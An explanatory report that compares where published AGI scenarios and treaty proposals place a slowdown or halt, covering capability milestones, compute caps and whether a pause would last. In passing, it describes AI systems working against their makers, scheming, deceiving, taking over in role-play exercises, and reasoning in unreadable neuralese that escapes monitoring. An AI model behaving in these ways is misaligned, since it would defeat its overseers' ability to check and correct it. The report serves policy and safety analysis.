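# Where published AGI scenarios place the point of slowdown

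## Scenarios, capability levels and what counts as a slowdown

AI companies already use AI systems to help build the next ones. If such systems come to do most of the research themselves, progress could become very fast, a process known as an intelligence explosion. It could end in superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has a method that would reliably align a system smarter than its makers, which means making it pursue the goals they intend. Several scenarios describing the path to superintelligence therefore have the leading AI project, or all projects together, stop or slow down along the way.

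Published AGI scenarios place the stop at different capability levels. Some would stop before AI can automate AI research at all. Others would continue until AI reaches the level of top human experts, or until it could first take over safety research from people. In the best-known scenario, the leading company slows down only after a superhuman AI researcher has shown signs of working against the company. If a project is going to slow down once, the level it chooses matters because people will have to work with and live alongside the AI systems that exist at that point until development resumes.

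### Forecasts and recommendations

In this report, a scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of how AI development could go. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) followed OpenBrain, a fictional American company, from mid-2025 to 2030. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they scrapped the draft many times before reaching a version they found plausible. In the first ending they finished, the race continues. They then returned to the branching point and wrote a more hopeful ending, in which the company slows down.

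*AI 2027* warns in two separate appendices that this second ending is not a recommendation. It considers the choice to slow down better than the choice to race, but it doesn't endorse many of the other decisions in the branch, and it calls the branch's technical assumptions about alignment optimistic. The ending is a guess at how people might muddle through. The position of the slowdown therefore reflects a view of when a frightened company might act, and is little evidence of when it should.

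The scenario's date for the decision to slow down or race is a guess, and it falls in the less certain part of the story. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, also runs a role-playing exercise on the development of advanced AI. According to its *About Us* page, the exercise starts in April 2027 of the story because that is the last moment that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The decision comes six months later. The dates leading up to it also depend on nobody slowing down earlier, because *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the timeline forecast behind the scenario, assumes no government or self-imposed slowdown.

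The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Going by the list in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, four of its six authors had also written *AI 2027*. Unlike that scenario, *AI 2040* is "a recommendation, not a prediction", according to its announcement. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed less to the sequel, explained the scenario's assumptions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to thwart the United States when that serves its interests.

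The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Such a low probability would be a serious objection to a forecast, but it matters much less for a recommendation, which should be judged on whether the plan would work if governments tried it and whether they could do better.

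Some scenarios are neither forecasts nor recommendations. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) lays out five plausible futures to help policymakers decide under uncertainty. A slowdown in such a set is one of several possibilities, and the writers need not expect or want it.

### The milestones

Most of the levels in this debate come from the AI Futures Project's writings, and the definitions are more exacting than the names suggest.

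The earliest capability level is the superhuman coder. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes it as an AI that can do the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The company must be able to use 5% of its compute (its AI chips and the time available on them) to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's top coder. The job does not include deciding which experiments to run. In the paper's main scenario, elite human scientists still do that, each directing a large team of agents.

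In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project switched to a slightly different term, "automated coder", meaning the full automation of coding. The two tests are not identical, but they mark roughly the same early point. The new model also forecasts full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one did. Such a revision need not invalidate a stopping point, which is tied to a capability and can move with it to another year.

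The next level is the superhuman AI researcher, which meets the same thirtyfold requirements for speed and numbers across all of AI research. It has to match the best human researcher at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to arrive after the superhuman coder because code is easier to check and companies have far more data on it. But they give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one, in which case a project that planned to stop between the two levels could not do so.

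*AI 2040* has the world pause at top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning an AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. This level requires more breadth than the superhuman AI researcher level, since an AI could in principle be better than any human at AI research but mediocre at diplomacy. In practice the two levels may be close together, or even come in the reverse order. Agent-4, the superhuman AI researcher in *AI 2027*, is already more capable than the best humans in most domains by the time its makers argue about whether to switch it off.

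The last level is superintelligence, which Kokotajlo and Lifland require to beat the best human professional at every cognitive task, by twice the margin by which that professional beats the median one. They place a "superintelligent AI researcher" between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence. It is vastly better than any human at AI research but not necessarily at anything else.

### The progress multiplier

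The same authors use a progress multiplier to measure how much each of these systems would speed up progress. A company has a multiplier of N if, with AI help, it makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in N weeks with humans alone. At 50x, a week yields about a year of ordinary progress. *AI 2027* puts its fictional company at this pace in September 2027.

"Progress" here means better algorithms, which get more capable AI out of the same chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress and growth in compute for the rest. AI researchers do little to speed up data centre construction. So when the multiplier in the scenario reaches 10x, algorithms make ten months' worth of normal progress each month, but AI progress as a whole is only about five times faster.

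The multiplier is also relative to the progress humans would have made, and human research runs into limits too. A 100x multiplier therefore doesn't imply a century of progress every year indefinitely. If human research would have hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, research at 100x would hit them after 18 to 37 days.

These are Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimates, on the assumption that training compute does not grow:

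| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time to next milestone, humans alone | Time to next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 4 years (15% chance of none) | about 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 years | about 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 95 years | about 2 months |
| Superintelligence | 2,000x | – | – |

In the first row, for example, four years of human work takes only months because the pace rises from 5x to 25x along the way. Over the whole table, more than a century of human research fits into about a year. The forecast is highly uncertain, with an 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence that runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100 if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

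The multipliers are small compared with the workforce behind them. In September 2027 of the story, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a human. That is the labour of some 15 million people, but it speeds up algorithmic progress only fiftyfold. The bottleneck is compute for experiments. Researchers have to test new training methods on chips, and thinking faster doesn't make the chips run faster.

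*Takeoff Forecast* estimates that the superhuman AI researcher would speed up progress roughly 25 times, using 900 times the labour (30 times as many researchers, each 30 times faster) on the same chips. The faster speed alone gives a factor of about 7, because each researcher has a thirtieth of the chip time per hour of thought, which is estimated to cut the pace to about 22% of what it would otherwise be (30 × 0.22 ≈ 7). Having 30 times as many researchers share the same chips multiplies this by about 3, and raising everyone to the level of the company's best multiplies it by another 2.5. A discount for the blind spots that copies of one system share brings the result to about 26. A survey of people who had worked at leading AI companies gave a second estimate of 24, and the forecast settles on 25.

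The evidence for the 25 is limited. The survey behind the second estimate had five respondents, and the 22% rests on informal polls, one of them of six people, that were then adjusted by judgement. The forecast also tried listing every way in which such an AI could help and multiplying the speedups together, but set aside the result, 417, because it felt too high. It openly acknowledges relying on intuition. The qualitative point that extra researchers help less and less when the stock of chips is fixed is more reliable than the figure.

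The multiplier measures progress in making AI more capable. Safety research may not speed up by the same factor, which matters for anyone planning a slowdown.

### What a slowdown consists of

Two people who agree on the capability level at which to slow down can still have very different slowdowns in mind. A scenario also has to specify what triggers the slowdown, what developers then do, and how long they keep it up.

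The trigger for a slowdown may be a treaty, a measured threshold or evidence of misalignment. In *AI 2040*, the slowdown depends on a deal between the United States and China, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example agreement. Under Plan A, the two governments set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together, which requires some way of telling how capable a system is. In *AI 2027*, the trigger is evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than the ones its makers intended. Evidence is the least dependable trigger because someone has to be persuaded by it. Agent-4's makers have only circumstantial signs, and in the racing ending the oversight committee considers them and votes 6–4 to continue.

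Developers need not halt at this point. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that under Plan A he wants AI research to move at a more regular pace, with progress every year, and the plan reaches a real pause only at the top-expert level. The safety team in *AI 2027* wants to shelve Agent-4, return to the weaker Agent-3, and have Agent-3 design a successor that humans can understand. Proposals also differ in what they would slow. Plan A deliberately holds back algorithmic research. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a staff member of Lightcone Infrastructure, which worked on the scenario, argued for restricting the supply of chips instead and leaving algorithmic progress unrestricted. He thought that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

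A hold is the period during which general capability stays at the stopping point, and the held systems are the AI systems that remain in use during it. A hold can be very short. If OpenBrain pauses alone, its nearest competitor will catch up in about two months. Plan A allows a hold of roughly a decade, which can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved. Kokotajlo doubts that a single stop would be enough. He expects that developers will have to halt at several points on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design.

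The points at which the scenarios place the slowdown all reflect one trade-off. AI systems held at a higher capability level may do more of the safety research, but they may also be more dangerous to keep running while they do it.

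## Stopping before AI can automate its own research

The most detailed plan for an early stop appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence with current methods. Under the plan, governments would stop AI development before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research, and maintain the halt for decades if necessary.

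### The case for stopping early

Nobody can reliably predict when an AI will acquire a dangerous ability, so a plan to stop just below the danger depends on a measurement that doesn't exist yet. A limit set too low would deprive the world of some useful products, but one set too high could be fatal, so Scher and his colleagues would rather set it well below the suspected danger. Their argument doesn't depend on extinction being certain, because they think even a 10% chance of it far exceeds the risks that governments tolerate elsewhere, such as in the nuclear industry.

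An early limit is also easier to enforce. While no dangerous AI exists, inspectors only have to prevent large training runs, which need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Once one exists, they must also police inference, the running of finished models, which takes much more intrusive monitoring. An AI that could do AI research would make enforcement especially hard, since its owners could use it to find more efficient algorithms and get around the limits on hardware. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building human-level AI, adds that people don't easily give up a system they have paid for. The developer will want to use it, and someone may leak or steal it.

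Supporters of a later stop reply that automated researchers could then do the alignment work far faster than people. Scher and colleagues grant that this might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are now, but still call it an irresponsible gamble. The first human-level systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and building better ones adds to the risk that the research was supposed to remove. People would also need AIs that already want to help, or a way of getting useful work out of AIs that don't. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely, and doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of having either.

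Aguirre uses an analogy to argue that a chain of AIs, each aligning the next, would fail. A fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who does the same for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every step may seem to work, but the company will do what the fern wants only as far as its leaders happen to care about ferns. The analogy assumes part of the disputed point, because a first-grader cannot shape or test a second-grader's motives, while AI developers can train and examine their systems, however imperfectly. Later stopping points depend on that training and testing being good enough at each step.

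### What the draft agreement would forbid

The United States and China would lead a worldwide coalition, each with a veto over its decisions. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

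The coalition would limit training by counting the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval, monitoring and listed methods only |
| New model, above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

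Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 H100s provide. The H100 is a common Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations at their full rated speed, or four years at a more realistic half speed.

Limits on compute wouldn't be enough, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink from sixteen H100s to less than one within three years, and eventually inspectors would have to worry about home computers. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.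 An approach other than deep learning might need far less compute still.

For these reasons the draft also bans research that would lead to more capable general AI or undermine the inspections. Scher and his colleagues think restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they would keep the ban as narrow as they could. They believe the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be a sign of secret research.

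Existing models would stay in use, and companies could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The halt would end only when conditions had changed, for example when alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, compares four scenarios for the geopolitical response to AI. It also favours a halt until there is justified confidence in continuing, which it says could take decades of research.

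### How capable the held systems would be

A limit of 10²⁴ operations is low. DeepSeek used about four times as much compute to train R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, and OpenAI used about five times as much for gpt-oss-120B, which it released that August. Neither was the best model of its day. At the historical pace of algorithmic progress, developers could match R1 within the limit about fifteen months after its release, and gpt-oss-120B about a year and a half after its own. New models under the agreement would therefore start at roughly the level of good open models from 2025, and the research ban would keep them from getting much better.

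Because the agreement leaves existing models in use, the most capable systems would be those that companies had finished before it took effect, rather than these new ones. In November 2025, when the draft appeared, the best models were well short of a superhuman coder. Companies have released much stronger models since, and each release raises the level at which the halt would start. Once a released model can do most of AI research, a ban on training comes too late to keep AI below that level. Scher and his colleagues believed that their agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that further advances could weaken it. One early sign of trouble they listed was models that improve by doing more computation when they answer, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

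### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, would stop before one system combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence. Some existing systems have only one of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and AlphaFold is expert only at predicting the shapes of proteins. GPT-4 was general, but it wasn't an expert and didn't act on its own. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" and wants companies to keep building them. He would also allow systems with two of the properties, under closer supervision, because he thinks they could deliver almost everything people want from AI.

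To prevent superintelligence, Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ operations on training and another of 10²⁰ operations per second on running a system, which is about what 100,000 H100s can do. He admits that caps this high are unlikely to prevent human-level AI, so he relies on liability and regulation for that. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would be strictly liable for the harm it caused, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers would need regulators to approve a safety plan before training began, and would need a guaranteed bound on the risk of major harm before anyone could use the system. Aguirre hopes that most companies would then avoid such systems until they could show them to be controllable.

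Aguirre's cap on training is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Aguirre expects his caps to become harder to maintain and would let an international agency lower them. Without a general ban on algorithmic research, the agency would have to keep lowering them.

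The line between two properties and three is also hard to enforce. Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy includes systems that people could easily make autonomous, and he concedes that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that doesn't fit that description. Since he wrote, companies have turned general models with expert-level coding skills into agents that work through long tasks with little supervision. On a strict reading of his definitions, the best of these agents may already have all three properties.

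### Plan S and what people would do with the time

*AI 2040* includes several shorter alternatives to Plan A. In one of them, a shutdown called Plan S, frontier AI research stops worldwide by 2030. Data centres and existing models keep running, but the United States and China ban large training runs and algorithmic research, and station auditors in each other's projects. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the scenario's authors called Plan S "a serious proposal" that "might even be better than Plan A".

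The sketch deliberately has no definite ending. In its preferred versions, governments stop making frontier AI more capable, spend several years planning a safer path, and then resume. If they resumed gradually, with safety checks at each step, the second stage would look much like Plan A. The two plans therefore differ mainly in the first stage, and whether Plan S is better depends on how well people would use the pause.

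One commenter thought a long halt should be used mainly to enhance human intelligence. He considered alignment so difficult that smarter people should decide how to approach it, and perhaps whether to build superintelligence at all. The author replied that a halt could also prepare the world in other ways, such as through better public reasoning or reliable lie detectors, and that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. He thought substantially raising a whole population's intelligence would take at least forty years, and probably more than sixty.

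A smaller group of enhanced researchers could come sooner. Another participant, who is starting an organisation to work on adult enhancement, said it would first require big breakthroughs in gene editing. He was more hopeful about genetic changes before birth, which he expected to be possible within a couple of decades. But the children would then have to grow up, so a halt that relied on them might need to last about forty years.

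There is little evidence about how long researchers without such enhancement would need. Scher and colleagues describe alignment as a young field that has made little progress, which is a reason not to rush but doesn't assure that a few decades would be enough. They also expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems more advanced than today's. During a halt, researchers couldn't observe those problems and would have to anticipate them through theory or experiments on weaker models. The ban on algorithmic research could also hinder them. One *AI 2040* author thinks it is probably impossible to solve alignment without making some algorithmic progress.

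### Whether a halt would last

The main objection to a long halt is that it would weaken over time. Scott Alexander made this case in Astral Codex Ten, speaking for himself rather than the AI Futures Project, and his first example was arms control. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, and its successor New START limited the two largest nuclear arsenals for about three decades. The arrangement broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in February 2026, even though it had been "a huge net benefit for U.S. national security", according to Kingston Reif, a former American defence official quoted in Axios' *Death of New START heralds "a world with more nuclear risk"* (2026). The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

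The Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which Scher and his colleagues modelled their draft's preamble, has done better. It has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. The treaty survived those failures, but Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that a halt on superintelligence couldn't survive even one.

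AI may also be harder to ban than the technologies in these precedents. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the draft's lead author pointed out that private companies develop AI, that more powerful systems are both more useful and more dangerous, and that not everyone sees the danger yet. The market for the ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned was worth only about $10 billion.

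A treaty could also fail if a country stayed in it but secretly kept developing AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander says a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A defender of the plan, replying to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, estimated that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal, and would struggle to stay hidden.

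These estimates are for Plan A, under which companies publish their algorithms and a secret project can copy them. A ban on research would leave a secret project much less to copy, but it would gain more from any progress it made because others would not be advancing. One of the scenario's authors imagined the year 2040 under a shutdown. Talks about restarting AI development are dragging on, and a hidden project with 100,000 chips has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient. The project is then only a few years from automating AI research.

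Meanwhile, training keeps getting cheaper. Alexander worries that a dangerous AI might one day need no more hardware than a university has, and that inspectors couldn't then find every machine. He adds that delay leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and concludes that a delay should last decades at most. These are strong objections to a forty-year halt but much weaker ones to a five-year halt. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they aren't confident it would be enough.

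### Restricting chips or research

Some defenders of a halt would tighten the restrictions to make it last longer. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted governments to ban researchers from publishing or teaching advances in machine learning, much as the United States has restricted knowledge about radar and nuclear weapons. One of the scenario's authors replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety claims, though he was open to it if there was political will for it. Another participant warned that if Chinese and American officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could then run it in secret.

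Others would concentrate on hardware. The Lightcone staff member's mild version would restrict only the supply of chips. In a more drastic version, the United States, its allies and China would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside. The commenter who proposed this estimated that if the deal then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, which would give them time to revive the deal. He also believed that most hidden chips would wear out after about five years. The *AI 2040* side replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, although a secret project would gain a bigger advantage if there were little other computing power in the world.

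Scher and colleagues had considered dismantling the industry too. They left it out because they wanted an agreement that governments might accept and that preserved the benefits of current AI, and they acknowledge that a country could break out quickly as a result. Dismantling has a great advantage if a treaty lapses, because a later government can't restore a destroyed factory by withdrawing from an agreement. But it also requires by far the largest sacrifice from governments at the start.

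In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson recommends starting with a ban on new AI hardware and chip factories, and letting capability rise slowly through better software. Plan A instead expands data centres during the deal, which would make any race after a breakdown much faster. Davidson's proposal isn't a full halt, but his reason for starting with the ban also supports one. Governments can allow more data centres later if they need them, but would find it very hard to destroy data centres their economies had come to depend on. He recognises that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that progress through software may favour models whose reasoning people can't read.

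### Choosing between Plan S and Plan A

*AI 2040* bases the choice between the two plans on how stable the deal is and whether more capable AI early in the deal would help with safety. Plan S is better to the extent that the deal is stable and early scaling would help little or add more risk than it removed, while Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and early scaling is both helpful and safe. Kokotajlo and his co-authors lean towards Plan A, with some uncertainty. They think even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so.

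The test gives no clear answer when its two parts conflict. If the deal is stable and stronger AI would help, governments could halt first and scale up later, and would lose little except the benefits of having that AI sooner. The harder case is a fragile deal and AI that is too dangerous to scale. Time may then run out under Plan S, while Plan A would produce systems that people can't safely use. Both problems strengthen the argument for dismantling the chip industry. Scher and his colleagues are close to this position. They don't trust AI to do the alignment work, and they admit that their agreement may not last long enough. If it doesn't, they write, world leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

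## AI 2040: a halt at the edge of automated research, then a hold at top-expert level

Plan A also begins with a halt, but it lasts only about six months. AI then becomes steadily more capable, under a limit that the United States and China set together, until it matches top human experts in the mid-2030s. The two governments keep it at that level while researchers work on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo explained the reasoning for this plan in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

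### From 2027 to 2040

The table compares Plan A with what the authors assume would happen without a deal.

| Years | Without a deal | Under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | AI does more of the coding but still needs human engineers | The same |
| 2029 | Companies race to automate AI research | The US and China make a deal, and training halts for about six months |
| 2030 | AI reaches top-expert level, then superintelligence | Training resumes under a shared ceiling |
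| Early 2030s | – | Both governments raise the ceiling together |
| Mid-2030s | – | AI reaches top-expert level, and the ceiling stops rising |
| 2040 | – | Governments hand some control to aligned AIs, and superintelligence follows |

In 2027 and 2028, AI still resembles today's. It disrupts some professions much as it has already disrupted programming. Companies still employ plenty of software engineers and pay them well, but the engineers spend much of their time overseeing AI agents that can't yet work unsupervised. People start to notice the effects on jobs, and AI becomes the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that events could go like this but will probably move a bit faster.

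The deal follows in 2029 and benefits both sides. Every company has to publish how it trains its models, so China can see American methods, while the United States keeps its lead in chips. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that China is losing the race at this point, so an enforced tie would suit it.

For about six months, nobody trains new frontier models. Technicians use the time to install monitoring equipment and modify existing data centres so that they can still serve customers but can't do large training runs. Later training takes place in new data centres that publish logs of their activity. The first halt would be much more painful if governments hadn't developed the equipment beforehand, because they would have to switch off the existing chips. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme would then need 6 to 18 months to get the new system working.

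The same companies resume training after the halt. AI then approaches the top-expert level over several years instead of one. People don't experience this period as slow, because the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33.

In AI 2040, governments stop companies from making AI smarter in the mid-2030s but still let them make more of it. The number of AI workers could double once or twice a year, and governments eventually cap chips and robots to limit economic growth to about one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the government pays everyone a dividend from the caps' revenue. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor puts the start of this hold at around 2035, which would make it about five years long.

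### A year short of automated research

The deal comes about a year before AI companies would have fully automated AI research, though they may already have automated coding. Under the AI Futures Project's test, restated in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AI counts as an automated coder if the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No AI in the scenario passes this test in 2027 or 2028, but one might by the time of the deal in 2029.

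*Takeoff Forecast* expected only about four months between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher. If that is right, an AI a year short of automating research would still be some months short of superhuman coding. If the gap is longer than a year, the AI would already be past superhuman coding. Plan A's first halt therefore comes close to superhuman coding, but superhuman coding is not the criterion for stopping. Kokotajlo measures the timing by how near an intelligence explosion is, and the election determines when a president is ready to act.

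He wants to prevent an intelligence explosion for two reasons. First, people would lose control of AI if systems they didn't understand built new ones they didn't understand either. Second, a company or country six months ahead could turn its lead into overwhelming power. At a more ordinary pace, a six-month lead matters much less, and competitors can catch up. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the development should take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

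The first halt comes at a similar capability level to the early stops that Scher and Aguirre propose, but its purpose is more limited. Governments use it to set up the monitoring that lets them continue safely, not to solve alignment or wait for better ideas.

A year's margin may not be enough. Kokotajlo worries that a company could make a breakthrough and start the intelligence explosion while diplomats are still negotiating. At the time of the interview, he thought there was a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. By that estimate, a deal in 2029 has about an even chance of coming too late for the first halt.

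This is one reason he now wishes the scenario had started differently. He would have the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. As a tentative example, he suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which may now use about half. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%. It would also slow China, because Chinese companies copy many American ideas. The United States could start without waiting for anyone's agreement.

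### How the ceiling rises

AI 2040 could have kept the world at the first stopping point, as in Plan S. Besides doubting that such a deal would last, Kokotajlo worries about secret projects. If the monitored companies keep making progress, governments can adjust the companies' speed to stay ahead of any secret project. But governments can't let them go too fast, because a secret project would probably be stealing the companies' ideas.

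In Alexander's account, both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and everyone in the world can use the resulting AIs. Kokotajlo describes a less orderly arrangement with no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, everyone can see what the others are training, and governments argue about anything that frightens them.

He gives the example of a Chinese company that develops a way for AIs to keep learning on the job. The AIs would quickly become better at many things, but the method might break the techniques that keep them aligned. Other countries would notice at once. If the Chinese regulator allowed the work to continue, the United States could object, threaten tariffs or, if it were frightened enough, do something far more drastic. Projects that are only somewhat frightening would probably go ahead.

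So the ceiling depends on governments recognising danger. Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve a system they wrongly believe to be safe. He thinks this is most likely early in the deal, when regulators and scientists have had the least time to learn. AI would then still be advancing from the first halt towards the planned hold at top-expert level.

### Growth through compute

Under Plan A, governments try to make most AI progress come from more compute rather than better algorithms. AI researchers can do little to speed up data centre construction, so this kind of progress can't accelerate into an intelligence explosion, however good the researchers become.

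Kokotajlo also prefers compute because it is reversible. Governments can shut down or even destroy a data centre, but a new algorithm permanently raises the level of capability because nobody can uninvent it.

He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more dangerous than bigger versions of familiar ones. He thinks a larger model of the same design is only slightly riskier, and that developers can probably keep using the safety methods that worked on its predecessor. A new design can make those methods useless.

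Written reasoning is an example. Today's models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, called a chain of thought. To use reasoning from much earlier, a model has to go back to its own notes, so it can't easily develop a complicated plan without leaving signs of it. A different type of model could instead pass its internal representations directly to its later reasoning, in a form people can't read, often called neuralese. Kokotajlo imagines that such a model might be five times as efficient, which companies in a race would find hard to refuse.

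More compute would help developers refuse an unsafe design. Suppose a safe design needs ten times as much compute as an unsafe one. If the supply of compute is growing quickly, developers will have ten times as much in a year or two and can meet the extra requirement. If the supply is fixed, the safe design slows them down tenfold.

The scenario relies partly on mandatory publication to discourage algorithmic research. A company that has to publish its discoveries can't keep them from its rivals, so it has less reason to look for them. One reader replied to the AI Futures Project that this underestimates the advantage of being first. Another pointed out in the project's announcement thread that a sudden algorithmic breakthrough would have a bigger effect in this scenario than in one that restricted chips instead. Years of suppressed research would leave easy discoveries unmade, while the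 number of chips available to exploit them kept growing.

That second objection is strong and related to Davidson's argument for letting software advance while restricting hardware. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's proposal a very reasonable alternative. The choice between the two proposals depends largely on whether new designs cause most of the risk of misalignment, which Kokotajlo presents only as a suspicion.

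### Why the hold comes at top-expert level

Kokotajlo calls human-level AI a "sweet spot". It is weak enough that people can probably control it with methods that aren't too hard to invent, and strong enough to transform the economy and do much of the alignment research.

The first part of this argument is that top-expert AI wouldn't be so different from what exists now. Alexander describes today's AIs as slightly misaligned but still easy enough to get useful work out of. He expects AIs to become harder to align as they approach superintelligence, because they will act more independently, be better at scheming consistently, and have more opportunities to do things that nobody prepared them for. They may also draw stranger conclusions from their training. Top-expert AIs will be somewhat harder to align than today's, but perhaps won't work against people all the time, so present alignment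 methods may still partly work.

People can also still judge what such an AI does. When it does a task that a human expert could do, the expert can look at the result and say what the AI should have done. Nobody could reliably do this for a system far beyond human ability.

The plan doesn't assume that these AIs are aligned. Alexander expects that people could contain them with enough care even if they weren't, but that nobody could contain a superintelligence.

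The AIs must also be good enough to do the research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade, so stopping at a much lower level would leave them with too little help, despite the extra time. He has seen this problem in role-playing exercises run by the AI Futures Project, about ten of which started with the United States and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A. In roughly two of those, governments let scientists do very little with AI, and after several years the scientists had made little progress on alignment. A new administration then removed the restrictions, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. The players chose these outcomes, so the exercises illustrate Kokotajlo's concern but provide little independent evidence for it.

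Holding at this level also gives governments less reason to abandon the deal, because in the scenario AIs and robots make goods so cheap that everyone feels rich. This is a real advantage over an earlier stop, but a smaller one than it seems. Kokotajlo thinks that even today's AIs, without further improvement, would change the world over the next twenty years about as much as the internet did.

The held systems would be less ordinary than the phrase "top human expert" suggests. AI abilities are uneven, so a system that had just reached expert level in its weakest subjects would probably be well beyond any human in its strongest. It would also think much faster than a person and exist in millions or billions of copies. Each of these differences makes it less like today's AIs, which weakens the argument that present methods would still be useful.

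Another difference is that AI can't yet do AI research on its own at the first stopping point but can at the second. From then on, only the agreement prevents governments and companies from using it to build something smarter, which takes about two more months in the scenario's default path. The long hold therefore begins after AI has reached the dangerous stage that the first halt was meant to avoid. The authors accept this because they believe the monitoring will work by then and because they want the AI's help.

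### From partly trusted experts to provable safety

Kokotajlo divides the alignment work of the 2030s into stages. At first, people only partly trust their AIs. Once developers can study the AIs without the pressure of a race, he expects them to discover that the AIs are misaligned. He expects the AIs to have vices that nobody wanted, such as occasional dishonesty, perhaps because of how they were trained, but not to be perfectly evil.

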